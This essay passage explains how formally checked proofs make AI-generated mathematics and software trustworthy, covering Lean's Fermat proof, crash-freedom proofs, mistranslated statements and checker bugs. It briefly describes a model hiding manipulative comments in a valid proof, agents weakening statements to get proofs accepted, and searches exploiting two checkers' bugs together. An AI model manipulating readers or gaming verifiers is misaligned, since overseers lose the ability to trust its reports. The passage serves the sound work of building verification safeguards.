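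The user has to run the checker on the proof itself in the real world, because a prompt stating that machines confirmed a researcher's proofs is only another record. If the proof passes and proves the statement the user wanted, it doesn't matter whether the predictor was imitating a mathematician, a novelist or a hidden manipulator.

With a sound checker, rarer valid proofs take more computing time to find but are no less credible. If only one sample in a million contains a valid proof, the checker discards the other 999,999 and never accepts an invalid proof by chance.

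Hubinger and colleagues considered this approach in 2023 and thought it covered too little, because people knew how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI. They also expected the checking process to have vulnerabilities, especially if a person read the output. For instance, a valid proof could contain comments written to manipulate its reader.

### What the 2026 proofs cover

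Their first reason has since become weaker for mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a complete Lean proof that its model Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. No one could read all of it carefully, but to trust the theorem, a reader only needs to examine its short statement and the definitions behind it, and run the checker.

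Many proofs are still not formally checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, all without Lean code.

Software has seen a similar change. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to look for crashes but can't try every input. The researchers turned each test's expected outcome into a statement about every input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof of that statement for the compiled program, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant,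 checked it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs, which cover 239 entry points in the libraries. Each proof shows that a single-threaded program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

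This is a large advance on what Hubinger and colleagues could count on, but the author still matters for some purposes. A library with a valid proof that it never crashes could still send a user's passwords to a stranger, so the user would have good reason to care who wrote the code.

The same project produced an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. OpenNET's news item *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the team also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and the standard version of Python. The results matched in 99.95 percent of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. The proof alone could not show how well the formal account matched the Python that people use.

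### A valid proof of the wrong statement

When the checker rejects false proofs, the easiest remaining fake is a true theorem that means something other than the intended claim. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark for models that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. A model was given the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). Its translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated claim was provable.

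Errors like this are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5 percent of the time but were faithful only 60.5 percent of the time. About a third of the statements that passed the automatic check therefore had the wrong meaning. An agent rewarded for getting a proof accepted also has an incentive to weaken the statement, and the harder the real theorem is, the more likely it is that an accepted proof is of a weakened version. A user can prevent this by reviewing the formal statement and locking it before the proof search begins.

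The written explanation needs to be checked separately. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not match the proof in the accompanying text. They also prove that, in general, resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking one short statement. Such a mismatch matters to readers who hope to learn the method from the text, but not to those who want only the theorem.

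### Mistakes in the checker

Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous math problem. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check, and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it because of an unrelated bug (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

Two independent checkers should rarely both accept a random false proof. But this proof combined the two bugs, so that the part Lean never inspected was one the old version of nanoda would accept. A search for anything that passes can find a single fake that exploits a separate weakness in each checker. The current version of nanoda would have caught this proof, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report.

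Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The remaining risk is mainly in the software that compiles and runs the kernel, so the developers also had an AI translate the kernel into the programming language Rust. A bug would then have to affect both sets of tools to go unnoticed.

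Hardware errors also limit how reliable a check can be. Gunn and colleagues consider a test for prime numbers that wrongly accepts a non-prime at most one time in four. Repeating it 64 times reduces the chance of error to less than 1 in 10³⁸. But they estimate a chance of about 1 in 4 trillion that, over a month, a memory error makes the program accept every number, and repeating the test more times doesn't reduce that chance. This error rate matters for cryptography, but it is hundreds of millions of times lower than the 1 in 10,000 in the table, which is why a checked proof can remain credible despite a very low prior, while a pile of news reports cannot.

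### What nobody can check this way

Most requests still have no formal statement to prove. A checker can confirm a theorem about an idealised agent in an alignment paper, but whether a real AI system meets the theorem's assumptions is an empirical question. Nobody has written a formal definition of "does what people want" that would settle it.

Other outputs fall between a proof and a story. Researchers can test a predicted drug recipe on real patients, but a trial takes years, may harm people and produces another log that could be wrong. That log is still much better evidence than the predicted one, because the researchers control how they collect it. A forecast, a history or policy advice may not be testable until long after somebody has acted on it.

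In the vault, a proof could show that the door's software never opens it without the right code, but not that the stone on the pedestal is the diamond. Checking the stone requires sensors or someone going in to look.
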